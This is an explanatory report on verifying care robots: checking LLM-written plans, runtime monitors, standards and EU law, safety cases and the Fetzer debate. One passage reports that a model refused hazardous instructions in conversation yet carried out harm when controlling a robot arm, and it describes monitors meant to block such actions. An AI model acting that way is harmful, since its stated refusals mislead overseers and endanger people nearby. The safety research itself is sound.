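A requirement about taking turns in conversation has to cover only what the robot does, because the robot cannot stop the person from interrupting. For example, it can require that the robot stop speaking within a second of an interruption, but not that the two never speak at the same time. People who are hard of hearing or slow to answer may need different timing, and only people who use the robot can say whether the chosen delay feels rude.

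### Can a formula capture dignity?

A robot could obey all these rules and still leave somebody feeling like an object. *In the Hands of Machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues more broadly that robots cannot meet the social and emotional needs of older people, and that almost every care task involves such needs. If this is right, a rule labelled "empathetic" may describe considerate behaviour, but the robot following it has no empathy.

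*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that what seems obviously reasonable to people in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and acknowledge that it is difficult to decide when a set of SLEEC rules is sufficient.

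In *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, Winikoff (2019) accepts that nobody can usefully formalise a principle such as "do no harm". He instead asks how a particular robot in a particular home could cause harm. With a robot like the Care-O-bot, for example, the person might not stay healthy because they get too little food, too little drink or the wrong medicine. "Too little food" might mean fewer than three meals a day, which is specific enough to check. Once every cause is this specific, the designer turns each one into a formula and requires that it is never true.

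At each step, Winikoff also asks whether preventing everything on the list would be enough. For health, he suggests it would not be, because people also need exercise, companionship and a sense of meaning. The designer can then add more branches, but the final judgement that the list is complete remains informal.

The same method works for some failures of dignity. A robot might leave somebody undressed with the door open, discuss their medication in front of a visitor, or wake them without a good reason. A designer can write a rule against each of these and check whether a model of the robot ever breaks it. This is worth doing even if the list of rules is incomplete.

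The derived rules can also cause new problems. One of Winikoff's formulas requires the robot to remind somebody to drink every 15 minutes once two hours have passed since their last drink. This might prevent dehydration, but an adult who has already said no could reasonably find it disrespectful. The Care-O-bot's television question raised the same problem, but here the formula requires the robot to nag. A limit on repeated reminders would help, but the designer would have to check it for conflicts with the original rule.

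None of this addresses Sparrow and Sparrow's point about emotional needs. Stegner and Mutlu suggest a different role for the robot, in which it does routine jobs so that caregivers have more time for meaningful contact with residents. Whether caregivers get that time depends on how the care home staffs its shifts, which no rule for the robot can control.

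## Checking plans written by language models

The checks of decision layers described so far depended on someone being able to write down how the robot decides. The Care-O-bot had 31 rules, and most of them became a few lines of a formal model. Many newer robots have no such list. In some, a language model writes a plan for each request, such as a person asking for their tablets, and the plan may change if the person words the request differently. Others use a learned policy, a neural network trained on examples that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Engineers can read every number in such a network, but no group of numbers corresponds to a rule like "if the tray is empty, lower it", so they have no rules to translate into a formal model.

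Researchers check the plans a language model writes rather than the model itself. A plan is a short list of steps, and a tool can check it against a formula almost instantly. If researchers assume that every step has exactly one outcome, the plan has only one possible run, so state-space explosion is no longer a problem. But every new plan has to be checked separately.

A designer can sometimes prove more by limiting what the language model may do. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a robot whose language model can only choose from a fixed list of commands. A modeller could represent this language model as a nondeterministic choice among all the commands at every step. By the trace-inclusion principle, a safety property that holds in the formal model then holds whatever the language model chooses.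 Such a property will usually hold only if ordinary software refuses some commands, such as handing over tablets when the person has already taken that day's dose. This approach doesn't work for liveness properties, because a language model that may choose any command may never choose to deliver the tablets.

### From an instruction to a corrected plan

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, describe a method for checking household plans before the robot starts. Their example is making tea.

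1. A person gives the instruction: heat water, add tea, serve.
2. A language model translates it into the formula ◇heat ∧ ◇add ∧ ◇serve. A program checks the grammar of the formula and, if it finds a mistake, has the language model try again up to three times.
3. A separate planner supplies an eight-step plan. The robot pours the tea, sweetens and stirs it, then pours it a second time before serving. No step puts a tea bag in the cup.
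4. A language model goes through the plan step by step, looking at up to five steps on either side. It keeps each step, removes it, moves it or adds a missing one.
5. The program repeats this until the plan stops changing. In the corrected plan, a tea bag goes into the cup before the hot water, and the second pouring is gone.

The formula is weaker than the instruction. It requires three things to happen in any order, so a robot that serves an empty cup, then heats the water and adds the tea, satisfies it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) nests the operators to put a robot's fetching tasks in order. For tea, that gives

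◇(heat ∧ ◇(add ∧ ◇serve))

This still permits an extra, empty cup at the start. To exclude that, the translator would have to add ¬serve U add.

The weakness hardly matters in this method because no tool compares the plan with the formula. The program extracts the names "heat", "add" and "serve", drops the operators and passes the names to the language model in step 4, so in effect one language model reviews another's plan.

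Grigorev and colleagues tested this on household tasks from VirtualHome, a simulated home, and compared each plan with a reference plan. The table gives the average number of errors per plan.

| Plan | Missing steps | Extra steps | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| After checking by the same Llama model | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
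| After checking by Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| After checking by Claude, without the formula | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

Claude removed 43% of the order errors but restored almost none of the missing steps. Leaving out the formula made little difference, as expected from the design. The order score compares the plans position by position, so a plan that lacks only its first step can count as wrong at every position. The original planner was very small, and current models would probably start with far fewer errors.

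### Letting users confirm the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses PRISM to check plans written by GPT-4. GPT-4 also translates the user's constraints into logic, then back into English so that the user can confirm or correct each one. PRISM reports which constraints the plan breaks, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts to write a plan that satisfies them all.

In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort three relatives one at a time from a hospital waiting room to a counselling room, and two pairs of them must never be left alone together. The solution involves taking a relative back to the waiting room, which one participant said they had never considered.

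Twelve people recruited through university mailing lists tried the system, though no robot carried out their plans. They rated it more useful and satisfying than GPT-4 alone, and thought its plans were better. With a version that lacked the step for reviewing rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because they could not get wrong rules corrected.

A rule can read well in English and still be wrong in logic. The printed template for a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. is

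□(Wednesday ∧ 6 p.m.) → ◇dinnerParty

The formula □(Wednesday ∧ 6 p.m.) → ◇dinnerParty requires a party only if it is *always* Wednesday at 6 p.m. That is never true, so a plan with no party passes. Moving the bracket gives □((Wednesday ∧ 6 p.m.) → ◇dinnerParty), which still allows the party to happen on Thursday. If a medicine reminder were translated in the first way, a plan would pass even if the robot never gave the reminder. Another template is meant to keep a robot cleaning until it finishes or its battery dies. Its formula has "battery not dead" where it should have "battery dead", so a charged robot satisfies it without cleaning.

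Users can also set how strictly PRISM applies each rule. If a rule is set below 100%, PRISM may leave it out of a check, and breaking it does not invalidate the plan. One participant set the rule against travelling without the counsellor to 70%. Four participants were unsure what the percentages did. Adjustable strictness is tolerable for planning a dinner, but a hospital would need to fix its safety rules at 100%.

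Mistranslation can be common. In a benchmark cited by *When the World Is the Test Suite*, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. A planner could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% matched the descriptions. Newer models may do better, but software can't tell that a solvable problem is the wrong one without some other record of what the person wanted. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) presents an automatic search for contradictions between a plan and its formula. This can reveal a mistake in either, but not a misinterpretation that appears in both.

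### Blocking actions during execution

Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, check each action just before the robot takes it. GPT-4.1 proposes an action, and a program compares it with a set of temporal-logic rules. If the action breaks a rule, GPT-4.1 has to choose another. Between runs, a second language model, o3-mini, reads the record and writes new rules of the form

□(situation → ○action)

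where ○ means "at the next step" and the action part permits or forbids something. For example, if the simulator rejects an attempt to soak a rag while the tap is off, o3-mini can forbid it in future. Here, unlike in the tea example, the formulas do the checking.

On 100 simulated household tasks averaging about 15 steps, this raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because o3-mini wrote rules after failed tasks, for up to two rounds, and the improvement was measured on those same tasks. It does not show how well the rules would work in an unfamiliar home.

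The system also deletes any rule that blocks GPT-4.1 too often. This stops a bad rule from trapping the robot, but a planner that kept trying to give somebody a second dose could eventually succeed, so a care robot's safety rules would have to be exempt from deletion. Gokhale and colleagues allow experts to supply safety rules, but o3-mini generated all the rules in these experiments.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) checks both the plan and the robot's movements. In its planning language, every action has preconditions and effects. Picking up a box from a cupboard, for instance, might require an open cupboard and an empty gripper, and its effect would be that the gripper holds the box. A program called VAL steps through the plan and reports the first action whose preconditions are false. A language model uses the report to repair the plan, and the best candidate plans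 go on to the next round.

With the language model Qwen3-32B, the method solved 98.5% of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home. The simulator supplied the planner with information about what was in view, so the test used no cameras. A conventional planner does as well or better with less computation when the goal and the list of actions use the same words, but it solved only 44% of the tasks when the wording differed, such as "hot" and "heated".

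For movement, the researchers learned 17 limits from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. One of them is □(clearance ≥ 0.48 m). The recordings contained only acceptable driving, so the researchers made bad examples by altering them, for instance by making the robot drive too fast or crowd somebody. A program then searched for formulas that the originals satisfied and the altered versions violated.

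The researchers tested the limits on two simulated navigation policies, blocking actions likely to break a limit when somebody was close. The share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other, and both reached their goals about as often as before. But the limits flagged only about half of 1,696 recorded contacts from the simulator.

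The complete system also drove a simulated robot through a crowded factory. The robot had a collision in one of five missions, when the crowd left no acceptable route. On a real wheeled robot in an office, the system typically reacted in 0.22 seconds to somebody who was too close, but took 18 seconds to produce a new plan. The office runs used a simpler distance monitor instead of the 17 limits. A care robot would need different limits, because it has to come closer than 48 centimetres to help somebody get dressed.

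### Fetching the evening tablets

Suppose that Bob tells his robot, "Bring my evening tablets after dinner." A correct translation is

(¬give U dinnerOver) ∧ ◇give

where *give* means that the robot hands Bob the evening box. The plan is to go to the kitchen, open the cupboard, pick up the evening box, go to Bob, wait until dinner is over and hand him the box. If the planner forgets to open the cupboard, a precondition check finds the mistake. If it forgets to wait, the formula does. Three other errors get past both checks.

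| Source of error | Example | Result of the plan check | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | the formula becomes ◇dinnerOver ∧ ◇give, with no order | a plan to give the tablets before dinner passes | showing Bob or a carer an example plan that the formula allows |
| Perception | the robot mistakes the morning box for the evening box | passes, because the plan names the right box | scanning a barcode on the box |
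| Motion | the gripper closes but the box slips out | passes, because the model assumes that picking up works | a touch sensor in the hand, with a monitor that reads it before the robot drives off |

The plan check therefore shows that Bob will get the right tablets after dinner, provided that the formula expresses what he meant, the robot's beliefs are true and every step has its modelled effect. *SafeInferCom* (2026) makes the last two assumptions explicit. Its verifier checks draft plans while the language model is still reasoning, and assumes that the world is fully observed and that every action has one outcome.

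Some methods also check perception. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a model compares the plan with the camera image and reports steps that don't fit, such as opening a drawer that is already open. It could detect that a cupboard contains no medicine box, but if it misread a label in the same way as the planner, it would approve the planner's mistake.

An instruction may be unsafe even if the robot follows it perfectly. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model lists the hazards of a command, given the room and what the robot knows about the person. Fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or make the robot ask a question. For example, if the language model flags as critical that nobody knows whether the person has already had their tablets, the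 robot has to ask. In tests that included 230 commands, the system accepted significantly fewer defective commands than existing methods and still accepted most harmless ones. Its weak point is that the language model may miss a hazard, and the fixed rules only cover hazards on the list.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single check is enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In its example, a caregiver sends a robot to three rooms to check on residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest. Before the robot moves, a check can reject a plan that omits the water or takes an active camera through a bathroom. Detecting that one room is closed for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building. Speed and distance have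 to be checked while the robot moves.

If the guarantee from each of these three checks holds with probability at least 99%, all three hold together with probability at least 97%, even if their failures are related. The 99% is hard to justify, and Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such probabilities from the robot's records as an open problem.

### Learned policies and the robots on sale

Researchers can check what a robot with a learned policy does even when it has no written plan. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores simulated runs against safety requirements written in temporal logic. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time were unsafe in 18 to 28% of runs. On another set of simulated tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful runs violated at least one requirement. The scenes contained no people, so these figures do not include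 hitting or frightening anyone.

Other researchers monitor the policy as it works. *OGAM* (2026) compares the objects the policy attends to with those it attended to in an earlier successful run, and stops the robot if the difference persists. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses the network's internal signals to estimate progress on the task, and flags runs that depart from the expected progress. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses another trained network to check each batch of movements before the robot makes them. All three methods give statistical evidence, not proof. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, lists certified robustness for a robot's whole course of action among the open problems.

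One study in *When the World Is the Test Suite* found that even a monitor that caught every failure instantly did more harm than good once its false alarm rate exceeded 2 to 3%, because it triggered needless resets. A real monitor with a 7.25% rate did worse than no monitor. A needless stop by a dressing robot could also hurt the person being dressed.

Some language models now control a robot arm directly, and their refusals in conversation do not reliably predict what they will do. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra, asked beforehand, declined all 15 hazardous instructions. When it controlled the arm's joints, it refused none of them and carried out the harm in four cases. The LEASH system uses a separate model to review the task, each action, and each gripper opening or pour. On 92 simulated tasks, it reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 11.23%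 to zero for GPT-6 Astra and from 61.23% to 12.68% for GPT-6 Luna.

Home robots are beginning to use learned control. Figure's humanoids, running a learned model called Helix 2.5, completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to company results reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Another company, 1X, sells its NEO humanoid for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to the Russian magazine Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes the touch sensing and force control in NEO's hands and says that the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

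None of this information amounts to a safety check. Figure's 56% measures task completion, not how often the robot broke something or came too close to somebody. Touch sensors make it possible to limit force, but they do not show that NEO stays within a limit. Engineers could put limits on force and speed below the decision layer, where they would apply whether a learned policy or a person in a headset controls the robot. They could then verify those limits without modelling the policy or the person.

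## Safety standards and certification for care robots

A maker who puts a verified force limit into a dressing robot still has to show that the whole robot is safe enough to sell. In Europe, the maker assesses the risks, reduces them, keeps a technical file and declares that the robot meets the law. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body also has to check the maker's work. None of the European laws described below requires formal verification, but the maker can include a model-checking result in the technical file as evidence that the software controls a particular risk.

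### ISO 13482

The main international standard for care robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants that help people move, and robots that carry people. The maker works through a list of hazards, tries to eliminate each one through design, adds protective measures where that is impossible, and warns users about any remaining risk. The list includes wrong decisions by the robot as well as mechanical hazards such as crushing.

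Formal verification fits into this process after someone has listed the hazards, as in the analysis of the dressing robot, and turned them into properties to verify.

ISO's revised standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is in final draft and close to publication. It covers service robots in both personal and commercial use, and adds material on functional safety, which concerns how reliably a control system performs the functions that protect people. ISO registered the draft for formal approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in mid-2026. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues note in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends formal methods at all but its lowest safety level. Functional-safety assessors would therefore be familiar with evidence such as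 a verified speed or force limit.

The revision also does not cover medical robots, and an earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has no requirements for carrying people. ISO is also working on ISO 25874, a standard for requirements that industrial and service robots share, but its working draft excludes lifting and transporting people too, so makers of robots that lift patients out of bed will have to find requirements for those tasks in other sources.

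### Speed, distance and contact

According to *Robotics* (2024), from the German standards body DIN, the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218 applies only in industrial environments. The working draft of ISO 25874 defines these as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A locked hospital pharmacy might qualify, but the corridor outside would not. Care-robot designers still borrow from the industrial standards. For instance, the handover requirements limit speed to 250 millimetres a second, the same as the reduced speed in ISO 10218.

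A 2016 supplement, ISO/TS 15066, describes two ways to protect a person working near a moving robot. One is to keep enough distance for the robot to stop in time. Suppose a courier robot travels at 0.5 metres a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, a common planning figure, covers 0.64 metres in that time, and the robot covers another 0.125 metres. The robot therefore has to start reacting when the person is about 77 centimetres away, plus a margin for sensor error. Most of that distance comes from the person's movement, so slowing the robot reduces it only a little.

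A robot that hands somebody a cup cannot keep 77 centimetres away, so it needs the other approach, which allows contact but limits its force and pressure. The industrial limits draw on pain thresholds measured in healthy adults, so a maker can't just copy them for frail people whose skin tears easily. To choose a safe limit, the maker needs measurements or medical advice about the people the robot will touch.

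### When a robot becomes a medical device

Two identical robots can fall under different laws because their makers describe them differently. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies to products that the maker intends for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or treating a disease or compensating for a disability. A robot that reads out diary entries, including reminders to take tablets, is probably not a medical device, but it probably becomes one if the maker advertises it as a way to improve treatment for heart failure. A robot that helps people dress is harder to classify, since it could be a household convenience or a way to compensate for a disability.

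A medical device needs a clinical evaluation, which assesses whether it is safe and achieves its medical purpose in patients. The maker must also monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. A notified body must generally assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Formal verification can support the software section of the technical documentation, but it cannot replace the clinical evaluation, because a medication reminder rule that works correctly in every run of a model may have no effect on how many doses patients take.

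### European machinery and AI law

Robots that are not medical devices usually fall under machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes machines for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances already covered by certain electrical or radio-equipment rules. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance, but it is less clear whether a home robot that brings drinks and calls for help is one, and its maker has to settle this early.

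The maker's risk assessment has to include foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Hanging a coat on the robot's arm would probably count. An environment model based on one careful resident's log would be weak evidence about such misuse.

The assessment must also cover hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour changes in ways the maker intended. This matters for robots that learn, and arguably for robots like the Care-O-bot that let residents add tasks. If the robot automatically checked each new task against the existing rules, its maker would have direct evidence that new tasks cannot block a medicine reminder.

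Software can be a safety component under the regulation. If it uses machine learning to protect people and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a notified body must be involved. A person detector that keeps learning in the user's home clearly fits that description. It is less clear whether a neural network whose training ended before the robot went on sale also fits.

Where relevant, the regulation also requires an autonomous machine to communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. It defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, and uses a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone in a danger zone. A patient being dressed by a robot may not be an operator, so the regulation, read literally, requires the robot to communicate this information to the nurse operating it but not necessarily to the patient.

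The EU's AI Act has further rules for high-risk AI. AI in a product is high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and exempted machinery from most of them. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. KAN, a German occupational-safety body, describes the machinery change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late and contentious amendment. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, says that robot makers won't, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The law firm Linklaters reports that negotiators considered a similar exemption for medical devices but left it out.

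| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where the AI Act's duties can be reduced because product laws, such as the one on medical devices, already give equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices and certain other products; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

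The December 2027 date could apply to a robot that follows the curtains rule, because the robot may count as an emotion-recognition system if it judges from a person's face or voice whether they are distressed.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the explanatory text, this excludes AI intended solely for user assistance or convenience. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers health. A medicine reminder would seem to be intended for assistance, but one that prompts somebody to take a second dose might well meet that test, so its maker cannot assume it is excluded.

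If a robot model is already on sale when the high-risk rules start, new units can still be sold under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. Whether this continues to apply to robots that receive frequent software updates will depend on which updates count as significant.

Makers also lack technical guidance. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for the purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI was available by then. It covers quality management, and the others were still in development.

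### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, too, the maker's intention largely decides whether a robot is a medical device. The definition in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them. A home robot outside that definition needs no general federal safety approval before sale, but its maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard.

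Great Britain has its own Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008. The machinery rules come from the older EU directive, so they were not written with machine learning in mind. Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under its post-Brexit arrangements. Its Department for the Economy (2026) expects the new AI requirements for machinery to include risk management, data governance, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

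### A safety case for a reminder robot

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and links each to evidence. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" when the argument may also concern security or reliability. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the FDA advocates assurance cases for medical devices.

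Suppose a maker wants to sell a medicine-reminder robot for people like Bob. Its main claim could be that the robot keeps the risk of missed and double doses acceptably low in a home with one resident, one daily dose and a carer on call. The maker could argue for this claim as follows.

| Smaller claim | Does model checking support it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reminder times and limits suit the person and the medicine | no | advice from a doctor or pharmacist; interviews with users and carers |
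| 2. When the robot believes a dose is due, it reminds the person or calls the carer within 15 minutes | yes | none for the model itself |
| 3. The robot never gives a reminder when it believes the person has taken today's dose | yes | none for the model itself |
| 4. The installed software behaves like the model | partly, if the tool checks the program itself | tests on the robot |
| 5. The robot's beliefs about the time and the dose are true | no | sensor tests in real homes |
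| 6. The person hears and understands the reminder | no | trials with people who have similar hearing and memory |
| 7. Reminders lead people to take the right dose | no | a clinical study |
| 8. The carer comes when called | partly, given limits on their other duties | records from the care service |

Claims 2 and 3 correspond to the formulas

□( B(robot, doseDue) → ◇≤15 (reminded ∨ carerCalled) )

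□¬( B(robot, takenToday) ∧ reminding )

where the 15 is in minutes. The maker needs both, because a robot that never speaks would satisfy the second.

The argument is weakest in the step from what the robot believes to whether the person has taken the tablets. If the sensor on the medicine box misses one in every 200 doses taken, the robot will give about two unnecessary reminders a year, all of which satisfy the second formula. Whether those reminders do harm depends on whether the person remembers taking the first dose, which the maker can learn only by studying people.

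Setting out the argument this way also shows what to recheck after a change. If an update alters the reminder rules, the maker can run the model checker again for claims 2 and 3 and repeat the software tests for claim 4. A new medicine box would require new sensor tests. A quieter loudspeaker would not change any formula, but the trials behind claim 6 may no longer apply.

### What regulators would have to specify

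Fisher and colleagues rated home assistant robots as having high autonomy, very complex decisions and medium potential for harm, but little regulation. Driverless trains make simpler decisions and are far more heavily regulated. The researchers divide robot software into three layers (reactions, rules and principles), and a home assistant needs all three. Model checking suits the rules layer best, and few researchers have tried to verify the principles layer.

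They also identified a conflict between trust and legality that the principles layer would have to handle. People will not use a home assistant they do not trust, and a robot can quickly lose their trust by refusing a request over a minor illegality. But a robot that does whatever its owner wants may keep that trust while breaking the law.

Existing certification, they argued, often assumes that engineers can list all the hazards in advance and that the list will never change. Neither assumption is realistic for a robot that learns in somebody's home. They wanted regulators to answer two questions precisely enough for a tool to check the answers:

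- What does it mean for the system to be safe? The answer should include things so obvious that nobody would tell a human worker, such as not hurting people.
- How busy will the system be? Otherwise, an air traffic control system could keep the skies safe by grounding every aircraft.

In a home too, a regulator who requires something like the Care-O-bot's fridge warning should specify how much other activity the robot has to cope with.

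Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for requirements first in the licensing of people who do the same job. A regulator could take the training of a care worker who gives out medicines and turn each skill into a test or a property to verify. Skills that nobody tests because everybody assumes them are harder to specify. A care worker who brought a patient tablets and found him on the floor would do more than remind him to take them, but a robot needs an explicit rule for that situation.

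The Machinery Regulation has since addressed some of these concerns. The maker has to consider how the robot's behaviour may evolve, and the robot may have to explain why it is about to act. But the robot must also respond to people "adequately and appropriately", and no model checker can test that until somebody defines those terms. Aviation is further ahead because its software standards have had a supplement since 2011, DO-333, that explains how to use formal methods in certification. None of the robotics standards that Fisher and colleagues list is a comparable guide.

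Regulators' expectations were still unclear in 2025. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) describes a workshop whose organisers asked regulatory and assurance bodies what evidence they would expect in an assurance case for an autonomous robot, and whether that case should differ from a safety case for a machine that a person operates.

### A documented hospital failure

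Fisher and colleagues use the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software contributed to patient harm, to show why forbidden behaviour must be specified. In at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave patients radiation doses hundreds of times greater than normal, causing deaths and serious injuries.

One fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, appeared only if the operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds. Testers could easily miss it because they had to make the right correction at the right speed. Model checking is good at finding such faults, provided that the model includes the operator's edits and their timing. Earlier machines in the series had hardware interlocks that could stop an overdose even when the software was wrong, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. This is a reason to keep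 an independent physical limit on a care robot's force or speed, even after verifying the software that is supposed to limit them.

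## What one case study shows about other robots, homes and patients

Almost every study of a care robot examines one robot in one building, but makers, regulators and nurses usually want to know about a different robot or the same robot somewhere else. A single study can support four different claims, and each claim after the first needs a premise that the previous one did not.

| Claim | Example from the Care-O-bot | Extra premise |
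|---|---|---|
| The method can be applied | A model checker can check the 31 rules of a real home robot | one successful attempt |
| This model meets these properties | In the Brahms household, the robot eventually believes it is in the kitchen whenever it believes the person sent it there | the translation and the model checker are correct |
| This physical robot meets them | The Care-O-bot near Hatfield gets to the kitchen | its software, motors and sensors, the house and the people all behave as the model assumes |
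| Robots of this kind meet them | Home robots get to the kitchen | the other robots, homes and people share every feature that the result depends on |

One case is enough for the first claim, although success with 31 rules does not show that the method would work with 3,000. The second claim is mathematical, so studying more houses does not strengthen it. The third requires observing the robot. The fourth requires either a fair sample of robots and homes or an argument that uses only what they have in common.

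### Fetzer's argument

The step from the second claim to the third started a bitter dispute among computer scientists. In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that the idea of verifying programs depends on an ambiguity. People can prove things about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and nobody can be certain how such a system will behave without observing it. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

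Ten researchers answered in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), which called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee, and that the same argument would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that he did not think verification useless, but that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. The two sides disagreed less about guarantees than their tone suggests.

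In *Fetzer*, a later message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) takes the claim that verification is impossible literally and refutes it. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if every program satisfies the specification, the proof takes one step. The example also shows that "verified" means little until the specification is stated. The Care-O-bot's kitchen property comes close to this trivial case if nobody in the model ever gives the order.

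In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise agreed with Fetzer about the limits of proof but thought him too pessimistic. All applied mathematics proves theorems about a model and relies on the model fitting the world, and Barwise thought models of computers fit better than most. He was more worried about users and surroundings. Compared with modeling a user, he wrote, "modeling the computer, or the solar system, is a piece of cake", because a model of a user may need to include what they believe, want and can physically do.

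Barwise's article quoted the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare as saying that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be worked out from its text. A reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that the quotation left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that restoring them did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the real surroundings or a mathematical model of them. For a care robot, the first reading makes Hoare's statement a claim about the physical robot, and the second makes it a claim about the model.

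McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, similarly distinguished two kinds of specification, using the example of a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport. An "illocutionary" specification covers what the program tells the pilots in response to its inputs, and can be checked from the program text. A "perlocutionary" specification requires the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on the sensors and radio and on whether the pilots obey. McCarthy held that a program could be proved to meet even the second kind, but only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft.

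For a medicine robot, the first kind of specification might require a spoken reminder at 5 p.m., and the second that the person take the right tablets. The theory needed for the second is harder to supply than McCarthy's, because pilots have training and a duty to follow instructions, while a patient may be asleep, confused or unwilling.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who wants to give up testing. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it leaves out, and the timing. Testing alone is not enough either. Paulson compares software to a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

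Fetzer's argument applies to care robots, since no proof can guarantee that a physical robot will never hurt anybody. But it applies equally to a processor that makes an error once in many years and to a sofa sensor that mistakes a heavy bag for a person, so it doesn't help designers decide what to worry about. The replies to Fetzer are more useful because they suggest finding the weakest premise and testing it.

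Some assumptions behind a proof can also be monitored while the robot is running. Luckcuck and colleagues describe work by Ferrando and others on runtime verification that detects when a robot's surroundings depart from what an earlier proof assumed. Such a monitor can alert staff that the proof no longer applies, but it cannot restore the guarantee.

### What carries over

Translation tools are the most reusable part of the case study. CRutoN could handle a second set of Care-O-bot rules once Gainer had extended its grammar, and it does not depend on the layout of the Robot House.

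Categories of requirement also carry over, at least as reminders. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, sorted 361 requirements into 21 narrow categories, such as showing the robot's status or making clear who is responsible for what. They then tried the categories on 448 requirements from other sources in six fields, including healthcare, and 412 fitted. A designer can therefore go through the list and ask what each category means for a new robot. The answer will depend on the setting, since "show the robot's status" may mean a coloured light at home and a message to the nurses' station in a hospital.

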